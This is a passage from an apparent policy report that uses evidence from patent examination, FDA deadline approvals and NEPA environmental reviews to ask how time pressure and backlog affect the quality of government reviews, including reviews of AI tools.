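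After examiners were promoted, the share of their secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by 9.7 points, from a high starting level (it averaged 86% over the two years). For active ingredients the fall was 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. There was no decline in the months before the promotion. The drop lasted several quarters and then faded, so examiners may have learned to work with less time per case. They may also have put in less effort for a while once their promotion was secure.

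Another change helps rule out the second explanation because it didn't require anyone to be promoted or supervised differently. In February 2010, the office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application, after leaving its hours largely unchanged since 1976. European allowance of secondary patents then rose, while allowance of active-ingredient patents did not. The promotion effect was also weaker when American examiners could have seen a European search report first, which suggests that using another office's search can make up for some of the missing time.

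Two hours is about a tenth of the time these examiners had, so it is surprising that adding them had a visible effect. The result deserves some caution because the reform happened only once and reached everyone at the same time, but it agrees with the evidence from promotions, which has different weaknesses.

### What doubling the time would buy

In 2001 the law professor Mark Lemley argued that the patent office was right not to examine most patents closely. Few patents reach court, so it may be cheaper to examine those few thoroughly there than to examine all of them thoroughly at the office. Lemley had to guess how much extra examination time would help, and assumed that doubling it would cut grants by 10%.

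Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced the guess with an estimate of 27%. The office was completing about 430,000 reviews a year at an average of eighteen hours each. Doubling the hours would cost $660 million a year in staff and save $904 million:

| Annual saving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fewer patent lawsuits | $491 million |
| Fewer challenges at the patent office's own tribunal | $112 million |
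| Lower attorneys' fees during examination | $301 million |

The first two items add up to $603 million, slightly less than the cost, so on administrative costs alone, the case for doubling depends on the third item. That item is based on the finding that examiners with more time exchange fewer rounds of correspondence with applicants, a difference of about half a round between GS-14 and GS-7. But the total leaves out the harm that invalid patents do by raising prices and discouraging competitors, which may be larger than all three items.

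For most reviews, doubling the hours stays within the range of the data. GS-14 examiners complete nearly 60% of reviews, and twice their present allowance is roughly what a GS-7 examiner already gets. The estimate is less certain for junior examiners, since nobody observed them with 90 hours.

With a fixed budget, doubling the hours per review would halve the number of reviews. In *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman propose giving more time to senior examiners in particular, because the shortage seems to affect them most. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) is more sceptical that extra hours alone would help. Its evidence includes rejections that examiners had cut and pasted, which suggests that some examiners would not use extra time to look harder. It favours closer early examination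 of patents already known to be important. The two positions are compatible, because enough time can be necessary for a thorough review without guaranteeing one.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Reviewers of new drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a deadline for each application rather than a set number of hours. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the agency's reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide nine in ten applications on time. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, and for other drugs it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997.

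*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the law set review deadlines, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its month-six level. Before the law, the rate in month six had been low. For ordinary drugs, the peak moved from month twelve to month ten when the deadline did, so there is little doubt that deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions.

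It is harder to tell whether the decisions got worse. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of 97 drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the strongest on a US drug label. The FDA objected that its own approval dates were different. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, dismissed the idea that deadlines affected safety and said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*.

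Carpenter then corrected the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reported the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many too. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so few that moving three or four between the groups would change the result noticeably.

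The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Records of advisory committee meetings led Carpenter and colleagues to suspect that the rush left less time for the last stage of review, when officials settle the label and plan how to manage known risks.

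Three economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disagreed. Two of them had worked on the FDA's side of the dispute. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they reran the analysis after correcting what they considered clear errors and adding variables they thought it had omitted, and the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. That is a weaker objection, because the law also paid for more reviewers, who could have improved reviews in general while the deadlines damaged the ones that finished last.

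The drug evidence is considerably weaker than the patent evidence because drugs don't reach the last two months before the deadline at random. Easy applications may win approval early, leaving the doubtful ones until near the deadline, and these drugs might have caused more trouble even if reviewers had unlimited time. Patent examiners don't choose which applications to review with fewer hours. The drug evidence still shows that deadlines bunch decisions together, and it gives some reason to worry about the results.

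Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might accept the risk. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and at the FDA it threatened the fees that paid for staff, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

### The December rush

Officials hurry even without a legal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of serious harm, including hospital admissions and deaths. The association was strongest for the drugs regulators had rushed most.

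Cohen, Gurun and Li describe this as clearing one's desk. Their study avoids one weakness of the deadline studies, in which a six-month clock starts separately for each drug and the slow cases collect at its end. Christmas arrives on the same date for easy and difficult drugs alike. The surges also follow different holidays in different countries, which makes a worldwide seasonal cause less likely. However, regulators still choose which files to finish before they leave, and that choice could be related to risk. Reports of harm are also an imperfect measure, since they depend on how many people take a drug and whether doctors report the harm they see.

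They suggest that a regulator spread approvals more evenly over the year or take a second look at those it made in a rush. An AI review office could do both with little extra work. It could stagger internal targets so that they don't all fall at the end of the quarter, and have a second reviewer re-examine a sample of December's approvals in January. If the reviewer finds no more faults in them than in a sample from March, the December rush is probably harmless.

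### Looking for rare faults

A reviewer's findings depend on how common problems are as well as on the time available. The patent office turns down about a third of applications, so its examiners expect to find problems. A reviewer of office software might see one serious fault in a hundred systems, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Nobody hurried them, but they gave up sooner when tools were rare because they had learned that most pictures contained no tool.

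Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases together, knowing that disease was common among them, they missed 12%. Because the cases were the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference, but a test session also differs from daily work in other ways.

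Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) suggest that the rarity of targets mostly changes how much evidence people want before they report one, not how well they can see it. When targets are rare, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers stay alert when targets became rare again. Airports use a related method called threat image projection, which adds a fictional gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners afterwards whether they missed it.

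Evidence on fatigue is mixed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial at 46 breast-screening centres in England, where two people read each batch of images. In one group both readers went through the batch in the same order. In the other, the second reader started from the end, so that the two would not both be tired when they saw the same woman's images. If attention faded over a batch, the reversed order should have caught more cancers. Among nearly 1.2 million women, the readers detected cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one, a difference well within chance.

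Food inspectors seem less consistent. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found that inspectors recorded fewer violations later in the day, and fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. This may be because an inspector who finds a violation has to stay and write it up. Someone reviewing AI systems is in a similar position, since every gap they note late in the day means another exchange with the vendor. But the inspection study is observational, while the mammography trial randomised the order on a huge scale, so it would be wrong to assume that fatigue always affects reviewers.

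Seeded faults are probably the most useful idea to borrow from this work, because they let an office estimate its own detection rate. The office could take the file of a system it knows well, alter the test results so that one group of claimants fares badly, and send it to a reviewer who doesn't know about the change. A precise estimate would require many such files. If reviewers miss 6 of 20 seeded faults, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. With 30 misses out of 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%, but at 40 hours each, 100 false files would take 4,000 hours, a quarter of the yearly capacity of the ten-reviewer office. Planting faults in parts of real files would take less time, but somebody would have to remove them before an official relies on the result. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the kinds of fault that are planted and miss other kinds.

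### From patents and drugs to AI systems

Whether a hurried reviewer tends to approve or reject too much depends on what happens when the reviewer finds nothing. At the patent office, the applicant then gets the patent. The OMB memo's independent review of the benefits tool is similar, because a reviewer who has no time to find gaps will pass on a clean assessment. An agency could instead ask reviewers to list the evidence that supports approval. An unfinished review would then delay the tool rather than clear it.

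That might produce wrongful refusals, but these studies provide little evidence about them. A bad drug on the market leaves a record of injuries, while patients who would have benefited from a refused drug don't know who they are. Carpenter and colleagues left unapproved drugs out of their sample, partly because the FDA's data on them were inconsistent. Patent appeals provide one indirect check. According to a summary on Techrights (2019), applicants whom hurried examiners turned down were no more likely to appeal within the office. This is mildly reassuring, although many applicants with a good case may find it easier to amend the application or give up. If an agency wrongly rejected a benefits tool, the harm would be just as hard to trace, because no claimant would learn that an answer could have come a month earlier.

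The contrast between the two kinds of drug patent suggests that, if AI reviewers behave like patent examiners, they will do less of the work that needs an open-ended search and a judgment when time runs short, such as working out whether incomplete rural records make the ranking unfair. They would still complete checks that have a clear procedure, such as confirming that the vendor tested the model on recent claims, so their forms would look as full as before. No one seems to have tested this on AI reviews, but an agency could do so by planting faults that each kind of check should catch and varying the hours reviewers get.

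None of the main studies changed the number of cases waiting, which is the pressure that growth in AI would create. The nearest evidence is earlier work, described in Frakes and Wasserman's policy paper, which found that the patent office granted more patents when backlogs and financial strain increased. Granting a patent can shorten the queue, because applicants can refile after a refusal, and it also brings the office further fees. An agency reviewing its own AI has no such fees to gain, but it may have a vendor who keeps resubmitting.

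The cut in hours could also be larger than any Frakes and Wasserman observed. Examiners' time per application falls by 48% between GS-7 and GS-14, usually over several years as they gain experience. The ten-reviewer office would have to cut the hours per review by 58% in three years to keep up with 69% growth. If it hired more reviewers, many of them would be new to the job.

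## Records of environmental review in the United States

The patent office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application, so Frakes and Wasserman could measure what happens when those hours shrink. Agencies doing NEPA reviews have no such allowance. They record when each review began and ended, but Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues (2020) point out in *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* that no agency provides systematic data on what its reviews cost. NEPA's records are therefore much better on delay and lawsuits than on workload, and they are weakest on whether the reviews were right.

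### How long an impact statement takes

Environmental impact statements, the most thorough type of review, now take less time to complete. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) measures this time from the notice of intent, in which an agency announces that it will prepare a statement, to the final statement.

| Year finished | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
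| Median years | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

The size of the improvement depends on the starting year. The median review time fell by 28% between 2020 and 2024 but by only 20% between 2010 and 2024, because reviews slowed in the early 2010s before they sped up.

Politicians often quote a much longer time. The White House puts the average permitting review for an energy project at 4.5 years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The figure probably comes from CEQ's older data on all kinds of project. Anyone who sets it beside the 2.2 years for 2024 will conclude that reviews now take half as long, but the two numbers measure different things:

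| Measure | Years |
|---|---|
| Mean, from notice to the agency's decision, 2010–2018 | 4.5 |
| Median, from notice to the agency's decision, 2010–2018 | 3.5 |
| Median, from notice to final statement, 2010–2018 | 3.2 |
| Median, from notice to final statement, 2024 | 2.2 |

The change of measure accounts for 1.3 years of the apparent 2.3-year gain, and faster reviews account for only one year. The mean review time fell from 4.5 years to 3.8 for statements finished between 2021 and 2024.

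A few very slow cases raise the mean far above the median. For example, five reviews that take 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 years have a median of two years and a mean of four. In CEQ's data, 15 statements took between 13 and 14 years each, and together they took more time than the 118 that agencies finished within a year.

CEQ prefers the median because it describes a typical statement, and a developer estimating the wait would probably prefer it too. An agency deciding how many reviewers to hire needs the mean, because the slowest cases also take up staff time. But CEQ measures calendar time, not hours of work. A review may stop for a year while the applicant redesigns the project or another agency fails to reply, and agencies haven't consistently recorded such pauses. An agency could also shorten its official time by doing more of the study before it publishes the notice.

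The figures also leave out unfinished reviews, which can make the average much too low when the number of reviews is growing. Suppose half of all reviews take one year and half take three, and the number started grows by 69% a year, as in the ten-reviewer office. The slow reviews finishing this year began three years ago, when there were far fewer, so they make up only 26% of those that finish. The office would report an average of about 1.5 years when the true average is two. The number of impact statements isn't growing this fast, so the distortion in CEQ's figures should be smaller, but published approval times for AI systems could easily have the same problem. CEQ suggests that researchers use survival analysis, which also counts the time unfinished cases have already waited.

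### The Forest Service's 33,976 decisions

Only about 1% of NEPA reviews are impact statements, so the timelines of impact statements describe a small and unusual part of the workload. The best data on the rest come from the US Forest Service, which manages 193 million acres and carries out more NEPA reviews than any other agency. Fleischman and colleagues analysed its records of decisions from 2005 to 2018.

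| Level of review | Decisions | Share | Median days | Share that went to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 27,961 | 82.3% | 105 | under 1% |
| Environmental assessment | 5,377 | 15.8% | 392 | 2% |
| Environmental impact statement | 638 | 1.9% | 882 | 12% |
| All | 33,976 | 100% | 131 | under 1% |

They conclude that the service gets most projects through review quickly. That is true by number of projects, but the 131-day figure mostly reflects minor decisions. More than a third of the projects involved special-use permits, such as those for communications towers, private cabins and guided trips, and 95% of those permits fell under an exclusion. Someone worried about delays to thinning a forest before the fire season would learn more from the medians for assessments and impact statements.

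Review times also varied widely by location. The median impact statement took less than two years in one of the service's nine regions and more than four in another. The Black Hills National Forest, which wrote the most statements (24), averaged 1.6 years for each, while six forests that wrote few took more than six years on average. Practice may explain the difference, but the Black Hills may also have had easier projects. Fleischman and colleagues add that a fast review may have neglected the science or the public.

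A lighter level of review isn't always faster. Around Lake Tahoe, the average categorical exclusion took more than a year, longer than a typical environmental assessment in ten other forests. In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, which covered about 41,000 Forest Service decisions, Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) also found that lighter reviews often didn't lead to faster decisions. Many delays came from tight budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to send information, and the requirements of other laws. Moving an AI tool to a lower risk tier may likewise save very little time if the vendor hasn't sent its test data or a reviewer who left hasn't been replaced.

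### Why the number of projects fell

The Forest Service began far fewer projects in 2018 than in 2005. It started more than 60 impact statements a year between 2005 and 2009 but only 19 in 2018. New environmental assessments fell from 614 in 2009 to 153 in 2018, and new categorical exclusions fell from 2,716 in 2005 to 1,218 in 2018.

Changes in NEPA's rules probably did not cause the decline. Fleischman and colleagues found no major changes in those years, and the smaller ones mostly aimed to make review easier. The service may have combined small projects into big programmatic reviews. The number of projects approved by district rangers, the lowest officials in the hierarchy, fell by about 40%, while the number approved by their superiors fell by only about 15%, which fits that explanation. But programmatic reviews should lead to more short assessments of single projects, and the number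 of assessments fell steeply.

Fleischman and colleagues think a shortage of money and experienced staff is more likely. Firefighting took 17% of the service's funding in 1995 and 51% in 2014. In 2011 only one employee had the expertise to inspect and manage the service's 967 leases for communications towers.

Morgan, Niccolucci and Berg (2021), in *Response to the journal of forestry article*, reached substantially different conclusions. They agree that the number of reviews fell, but found that the budgets supporting NEPA work were flat or increasing, and that several land-management activities grew while others held steady or declined. They argue that the amount of work done on the ground measures success better than the number of reviews, and that spending on reviews leaves the service less money for work on the land.

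Fleischman replied online that the budget increase was not statistically significant, so the two papers hardly disagreed about money. They did differ over unfinished reviews, which Fleischman had left out because the database doesn't reliably separate projects still in progress from those the service had dropped. In the discussion below the reply, a reader quotes Morgan and colleagues as counting more than 880 unfinished reviews that would take longer than the five months in the original paper. Fleischman says that including unfinished reviews makes little difference.

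Neither side can show what caused the decline. Even with a flat budget, the service could be short of reviewers if fires keep taking experienced people away. But if some activities grew while reviews halved, each review may have covered more land. Morgan and colleagues also found that review times fell very little over fifteen years. If the same staff had been handling half as many projects, the remaining reviews should have become much faster, so either the service had less capacity for reviews or the remaining projects were harder.

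If staffing was the cause, the Forest Service dealt with overload by starting less work. An agency reviewing its own AI could do the same. Its median review time and backlog might then look acceptable even though staff were not proposing useful tools because they expected review to take too long.

### One lawsuit in 450, or more than one in four

Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, found that about one in 450 NEPA decisions led to a lawsuit. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, studied 355 major projects and found that 28% of those needing an impact statement were challenged in court. People who think NEPA works well tend to quote the first figure, while those who want to cut it back tend to quote the second.

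The 292 lawsuits in the Forest Service's records amount to 0.9% of all decisions. About 77 of them concerned impact statements (12% of 638) and about 108 concerned environmental assessments (2% of 5,377). The remaining lawsuits, roughly 107, concerned exclusions (0.4% of nearly 28,000). Impact statements were 1.9% of the decisions but about a quarter of the lawsuits.

The national figures can be reconciled in much the same way. If 1% of reviews are impact statements and 28% of those go to court, lawsuits over impact statements alone would affect 0.28% of all reviews, or about one in 360, which is already more than the one in 450 figure for all reviews. It is plausible either that impact statements make up rather less than 1% of reviews or that those for large energy and transport projects go to court more often than others.

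An agency deciding how many lawyers to employ can use the litigation rate for all decisions, but a company planning a pipeline should use the rate for similar projects. In the same way, a low complaint rate across 3,600 federal uses of AI would reveal very little about the tools that decide benefit claims, because most of the other tools transcribe meetings or sort email.

It's harder to say how much delay the lawsuits cause. Joule Post cites a 2025 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, that found nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed an impact statement faced a court challenge. Challenged projects took 53 months to begin operating, compared with 38 for the others. Some of that 15-month gap would probably exist without lawsuits, since people are more likely to sue over projects that are already complicated or unpopular.

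The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the lawsuits delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years, Joule Post reports. Cases that reach an appeals court usually last longer than those that end before an appeal, so this average overstates the delay from an ordinary lawsuit.

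### Reviews written for a judge

The indirect costs of lawsuits may far exceed the cost of the delays they cause directly. In *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, a survey of the evidence published in November 2026, Bagley concludes that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from what agencies and developers do to protect themselves against possible lawsuits. NEPA requires an agency to consider effects and alternatives but does not specify how much consideration is enough. The agency can't be sure beforehand which omission a judge will object to, so it studies more alternatives and commissions more reports.

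Two earlier studies that Fleischman and colleagues describe support this account. In one, NEPA team leaders reported that they chose between an assessment and an impact statement based mainly on the risk of controversy and lawsuits rather than the project's likely effects. The other found that planners made projects less ambitious and carried out detailed analyses to avoid being sued.

The Forest Service lost 21% of its resolved cases. If that rate applied to the 12% of impact statements that went to court, the agency was defeated on about 2.5% of all its impact statements. Even if each defeat caused a four-year delay, the average delay would be about five weeks per statement, which could hardly justify years of extra study. But agencies may lose so rarely because they prepare so heavily. If so, the number of defeats is a poor measure of how much of their work is due to the threat of a lawsuit.

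Bagley finds strong support for the claim that federal permitting substantially hinders building, but no reliable estimate of how much. Even a careful comparison of projects leaves out those that developers abandoned or redesigned before applying. Agencies might also do much of the same work without NEPA. A timber sale, for example, needs a survey of the trees anyway.

Bagley argues that time limits are unlikely to achieve much, because a deadline leaves agencies just as afraid of losing in court. The Forest Service studies put more weight on money and staff. Both explanations can be true, since fear of lawsuits can add hours to each review while a staff shortage lengthens the wait for those hours. But they suggest different remedies. Hiring reviewers would shorten the queue under either explanation, though if Bagley is right, some of the new staff would do work that is useful only in court.

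### Evidence on quality

That work is wasted if it doesn't also find environmental problems, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Court results are the easiest measure to obtain. Of 241 resolved Forest Service cases, the service won 67%, lost 21% and settled 12%. Between 1989 and 2008 it had won 54%. The rise could reflect better reviews, weaker cases from opponents or more lenient judges.

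A judge decides whether the agency considered the effects properly, not whether its forecasts came true. Courts also see very few of the small reviews. Lawsuits challenge about 0.4% of exclusions, so a bad exclusion would usually not reach a court.

Until 2018, the Environmental Protection Agency graded draft impact statements, partly on whether they contained adequate information. The grades measured quality directly, but they reflected one agency's reading of a document before anyone had built the project.

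A better test of environmental impact statements is to compare their forecasts with what happened. In the best-known American attempt, *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Culhane, Friesema and Beecher checked 239 forecasts from 29 statements. Few were clearly wrong, but many were so vague that almost any result would have fit them. Nothing on a comparable scale seems to have become a routine part of NEPA since. Without such checks, nobody can say whether the statements finished in 2024 were worse than those from 2019, which took longer, or were just as good with less padding.

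Final environmental impact statements from 2013 to 2018 had a mean length of 661 pages and a median of 447, according to the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ). Length is a poor measure of how thorough a review was, because agencies may add pages to discourage lawsuits.

There is better evidence that NEPA changed what agencies did. Fleischman and colleagues recount how the Forest Service, which had mostly employed foresters, had to hire specialists in many other fields to write its reviews. Lawsuits based partly on NEPA halted its timber operations in the Pacific Northwest in the 1980s, and the service then adopted a new approach to managing whole ecosystems. These changes don't give a detection rate, but they make it hard to argue that the reviews were only paperwork.

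AI reviewers could do much better at checking forecasts, and fairly cheaply. Before launch, an impact assessment for the benefits tool could predict how often the tool will rank a valid rural claim in the bottom tenth of the queue. Six months later, someone could compare that prediction with the claims caseworkers had decided by then, whereas a forecast about a fish population below a dam might take decades to check. The prediction has to be a number, because "some risk of bias" would be as hard to refute as the vague forecasts in the old impact statements.

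### Page limits and deadlines

Farber (2026), in *What's Left of NEPA?*, writes that changes over the past three years have dramatically weakened the law. They began in 2023, when Congress gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish an environmental assessment. Congress also limited the main text of an impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex project. The median statement from 2013 to 2018 was well over 300 pages. But appendices don't count toward the limit, so an agency can comply by moving material into them without reducing the work of the review.

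An agency can also extend the two-year deadline. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues, 2026), a letter opposing further changes, cites the median of 2.2 years as evidence that recent reforms are already working. That conclusion is premature. CEQ states that its data can't yet show the deadline's effect, because agencies began many of the statements finished in 2024 before the deadline existed. The share finished within two years was 41% in both 2022 and 2024.

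If the deadline does start to constrain agencies, the FDA's experience suggests looking closely at statements finished in the last few weeks before it. Researchers could compare the forecasts in those statements with the forecasts in statements finished several months early, but they would face the same difficulty as Carpenter and colleagues, because hard projects are more likely to take until the deadline.

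### Weaker courts

The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a railway that would carry oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the impact statement, about 3,600 pages long, for paying too little attention to the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court held that the statement did not need to cover those effects. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, explains that the Court also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects a review covers and how well it describes them. If Bagley is right about defensive work, the ruling should shorten reviews even though it set no deadline, because agencies now have less reason to fear leaving something out.

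CEQ had withdrawn its government-wide regulations the month before the ruling, leaving agencies to rely on their own procedures. Those procedures must now change again. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which gives agencies until June 2027 to rewrite them, according to Joule Post. The law also makes much larger changes to what happens in court:

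| | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who may sue | Anyone who claims injury from the decision | Only people who raised the issue during the comment period and allege direct harm |
| If the court finds the review inadequate | It could cancel the approval or halt construction | It can only send the review back, and the project may continue meanwhile |

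Joule Post calls the 150-day deadline for filing lawsuits the sharpest single change. Bagley, writing before the law passed, expected little from shorter deadlines. Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, doesn't think the shorter deadline matters much either, because people who have followed a project usually sue quickly. Both think that what a court can do after it finds a fault matters far more.

Bagley, Bookbinder, and Camacho and colleagues appear to differ on whether it would be good for agencies to fear the courts less. Bagley treats the work agencies do to guard against lawsuits mainly as a burden. Bookbinder predicts that agencies will put minimal effort into reviews once a bad one can no longer stop a project. He concedes, though, that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits, because agencies usually reach the same decision after correcting the paperwork. Camacho and colleagues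 object that developers could go ahead with projects that agencies had approved illegally. It is quite possible that they are all partly right, and that agencies will drop both the padding and some of the useful study.

BAAJA also increases the pressure to finish on time. Bookbinder describes the penalties for missing a deadline in the bill as first introduced. The agency's senior career staff would have to spend at least half of each week fixing the delay, and its head could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the delay ended. The Senate made clear that the travel ban can also apply to the head of the Army Corps of Engineers, according to ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*. Officials face no comparable penalty if their review misses a serious effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues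 that Congress must also pay for enough agency capacity to do permitting well. Without that capacity, strict deadlines and weak court oversight would both encourage less thorough reviews.

OMB's AI memo gives the public no right to sue, so an agency reviewing its own benefits tool already has little reason to write a review that would hold up in court. That makes a 3,600-page assessment less likely and a signed form with little analysis behind it more likely. NEPA as it will operate under BAAJA may therefore be a closer precedent for AI review than NEPA's previous fifty years.

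The recent changes have not yet produced results to learn from. CEQ's series ends in December 2024, before the ruling, the withdrawal of the regulations and the new law. The first statements begun under the two-year deadline fell due only in mid-2025, and the new limits on courts are two days old. Timelines for 2025 and 2026 will probably show faster reviews, but they won't settle the argument between Bagley and Bookbinder. Settling it would require sampling statements from before and after the change, waiting for the projects to be built, and counting the unpredicted harms in each group.

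## Records of class-based environmental permits

The Forest Service makes more than four in five of its decisions under categorical exclusions, so the quality of most of its reviews depends on how well the excluded classes are defined. Agencies can also study a whole plan in a programmatic review, or issue a general permit that approves in advance any project meeting its limits and conditions. In all three cases, agencies do most of the work before anyone proposes a particular project.

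### Excluding a class of actions

Many agencies manage land with invasive plants and animals, and they control them in much the same ways. The National Park Service has a categorical exclusion for this work. Seven Interior Department bureaus estimated that they had applied it nearly 200 times in one year, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026).

To create an exclusion, an agency has to show that the actions in the class normally have no significant effect. *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*, by CEQ's chairman (Scarlett, 2026), sets out the steps. The agency writes up its evidence, consults CEQ (typically for 30 days) and publishes a notice, but NEPA doesn't require it to invite public comment. The evidence can be past environmental assessments that found no significant impact, another agency's exclusion for similar work,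 published research or expert judgment. The exclusion should also state its limits, such as a maximum length for a road.

Scarlett takes "normally" to mean "considerably more often than not", which leaves room for many exceptions. In a class of 1,000 projects where 80% are harmless, staff who catch 90% of the 200 harmful ones would still let 20 go ahead without further study. If 99% were harmless, staff with the same catch rate would miss only one.

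Staff catch the exceptions by looking for "extraordinary circumstances", such as an endangered species on the site, that make a significant effect likely. If they find one, the agency can still forgo a longer review if it concludes that the effect will not be significant or changes the project, for instance by having a crew pull weeds by hand beside a stream instead of spraying them. In either case, it briefly records its reasons. Otherwise, it must prepare an environmental assessment or an impact statement.

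Since 2023, agencies have also been able to borrow each other's exclusions. The borrower consults the agency that wrote the exclusion, tells the public that it plans to use it and records the adoption. It does not have to gather its own evidence. In June 2025 the Interior Department borrowed 15 exclusions, nine of them from the Forest Service, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Adopts Categorical Exclusions under NEPA Section 109*. A year later the Energy Department borrowed two from the Department of Agriculture, according to *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (June 16, 2026)*.

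Borrowing an exclusion makes sense for weeds, which don't change with the owner of the land, but it is riskier when the original evidence came from a different landscape. An agency may keep using a borrowed exclusion after the agency that wrote it has narrowed or withdrawn it, provided the original reasoning remains valid. If the first agency acted because it had seen damage, the borrower needs to learn of the damage and decide whether it could also happen on its own land.

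The White House counts 195 exclusions adopted between January 2025 and June 2026, a substantial number given that CEQ's database lists more than 2,000 from over 80 agencies. The White House does not separate new exclusions from borrowed ones in its count. It also reports that agencies are using exclusions at a higher rate, but does not give the rate. The fastest review it cites is the Forest Service's 16-day review of a project to harvest 475 acres of fire-killed trees and replant. The Forest Service's median review for an exclusion took 105 days between 2005 and 2018.

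### One study for many solar farms

In 2012 the Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, completed a programmatic impact statement for solar power on public land in six southwestern states. Under the resulting plan, the bureau would encourage solar farms in 17 zones totaling about 285,000 acres and bar them from about 79 million acres. The plan also set standard measures to protect water and wildlife, but it did not approve any solar farm.

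Developers won parcels in one of the zones, Dry Lake near Las Vegas, at an auction in 2014. They proposed three solar farms, and the bureau wrote an environmental assessment for each that relied on the programmatic statement. The bureau did not have to reconsider whether Dry Lake suited solar power, but it still had to study what depended on the parcel and the design, such as the desert tortoises living there and how the panels would alter drainage. The Interior Department approved all three farms in June 2015 and said the reviews had taken less than ten months, under half the time of earlier reviews that started from scratch.

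Some of that saving came from the choice of land. The bureau had placed its zones where it expected few conflicts, so Dry Lake might have passed quickly under the old system too. Steering developers towards easy sites is a benefit, but it is different from reviewing the same site faster.

The plan also saved nothing where developers did not want to build. A 2013 auction in Colorado's zones drew no bids. In December 2024 the bureau adopted a new plan that opened about 31 million acres in 11 states to applications. The new plan gives developers far more choice, but the bureau could not study that much land as closely as it had studied the zones, so more work is left for the later reviews.

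Developers who rely on a shared review also depend on the agency to finish it. In October 2025 the bureau dropped a joint review of seven large solar projects in Esmeralda County, Nevada, and told the developers that they could apply separately.

### A general permit for small wetland losses

Anyone who wants to put soil or gravel into a federally protected wetland needs permission from the US Army Corps of Engineers. For an individual permit, the Corps reviews the specific project and usually notifies the public. Since 1977 it has also issued nationwide permits, which are general permits for common kinds of work such as stabilising a river bank. By law, the activities under each nationwide permit must be similar and cause only minimal harm, separately and together, and the permit can last no more than five years.

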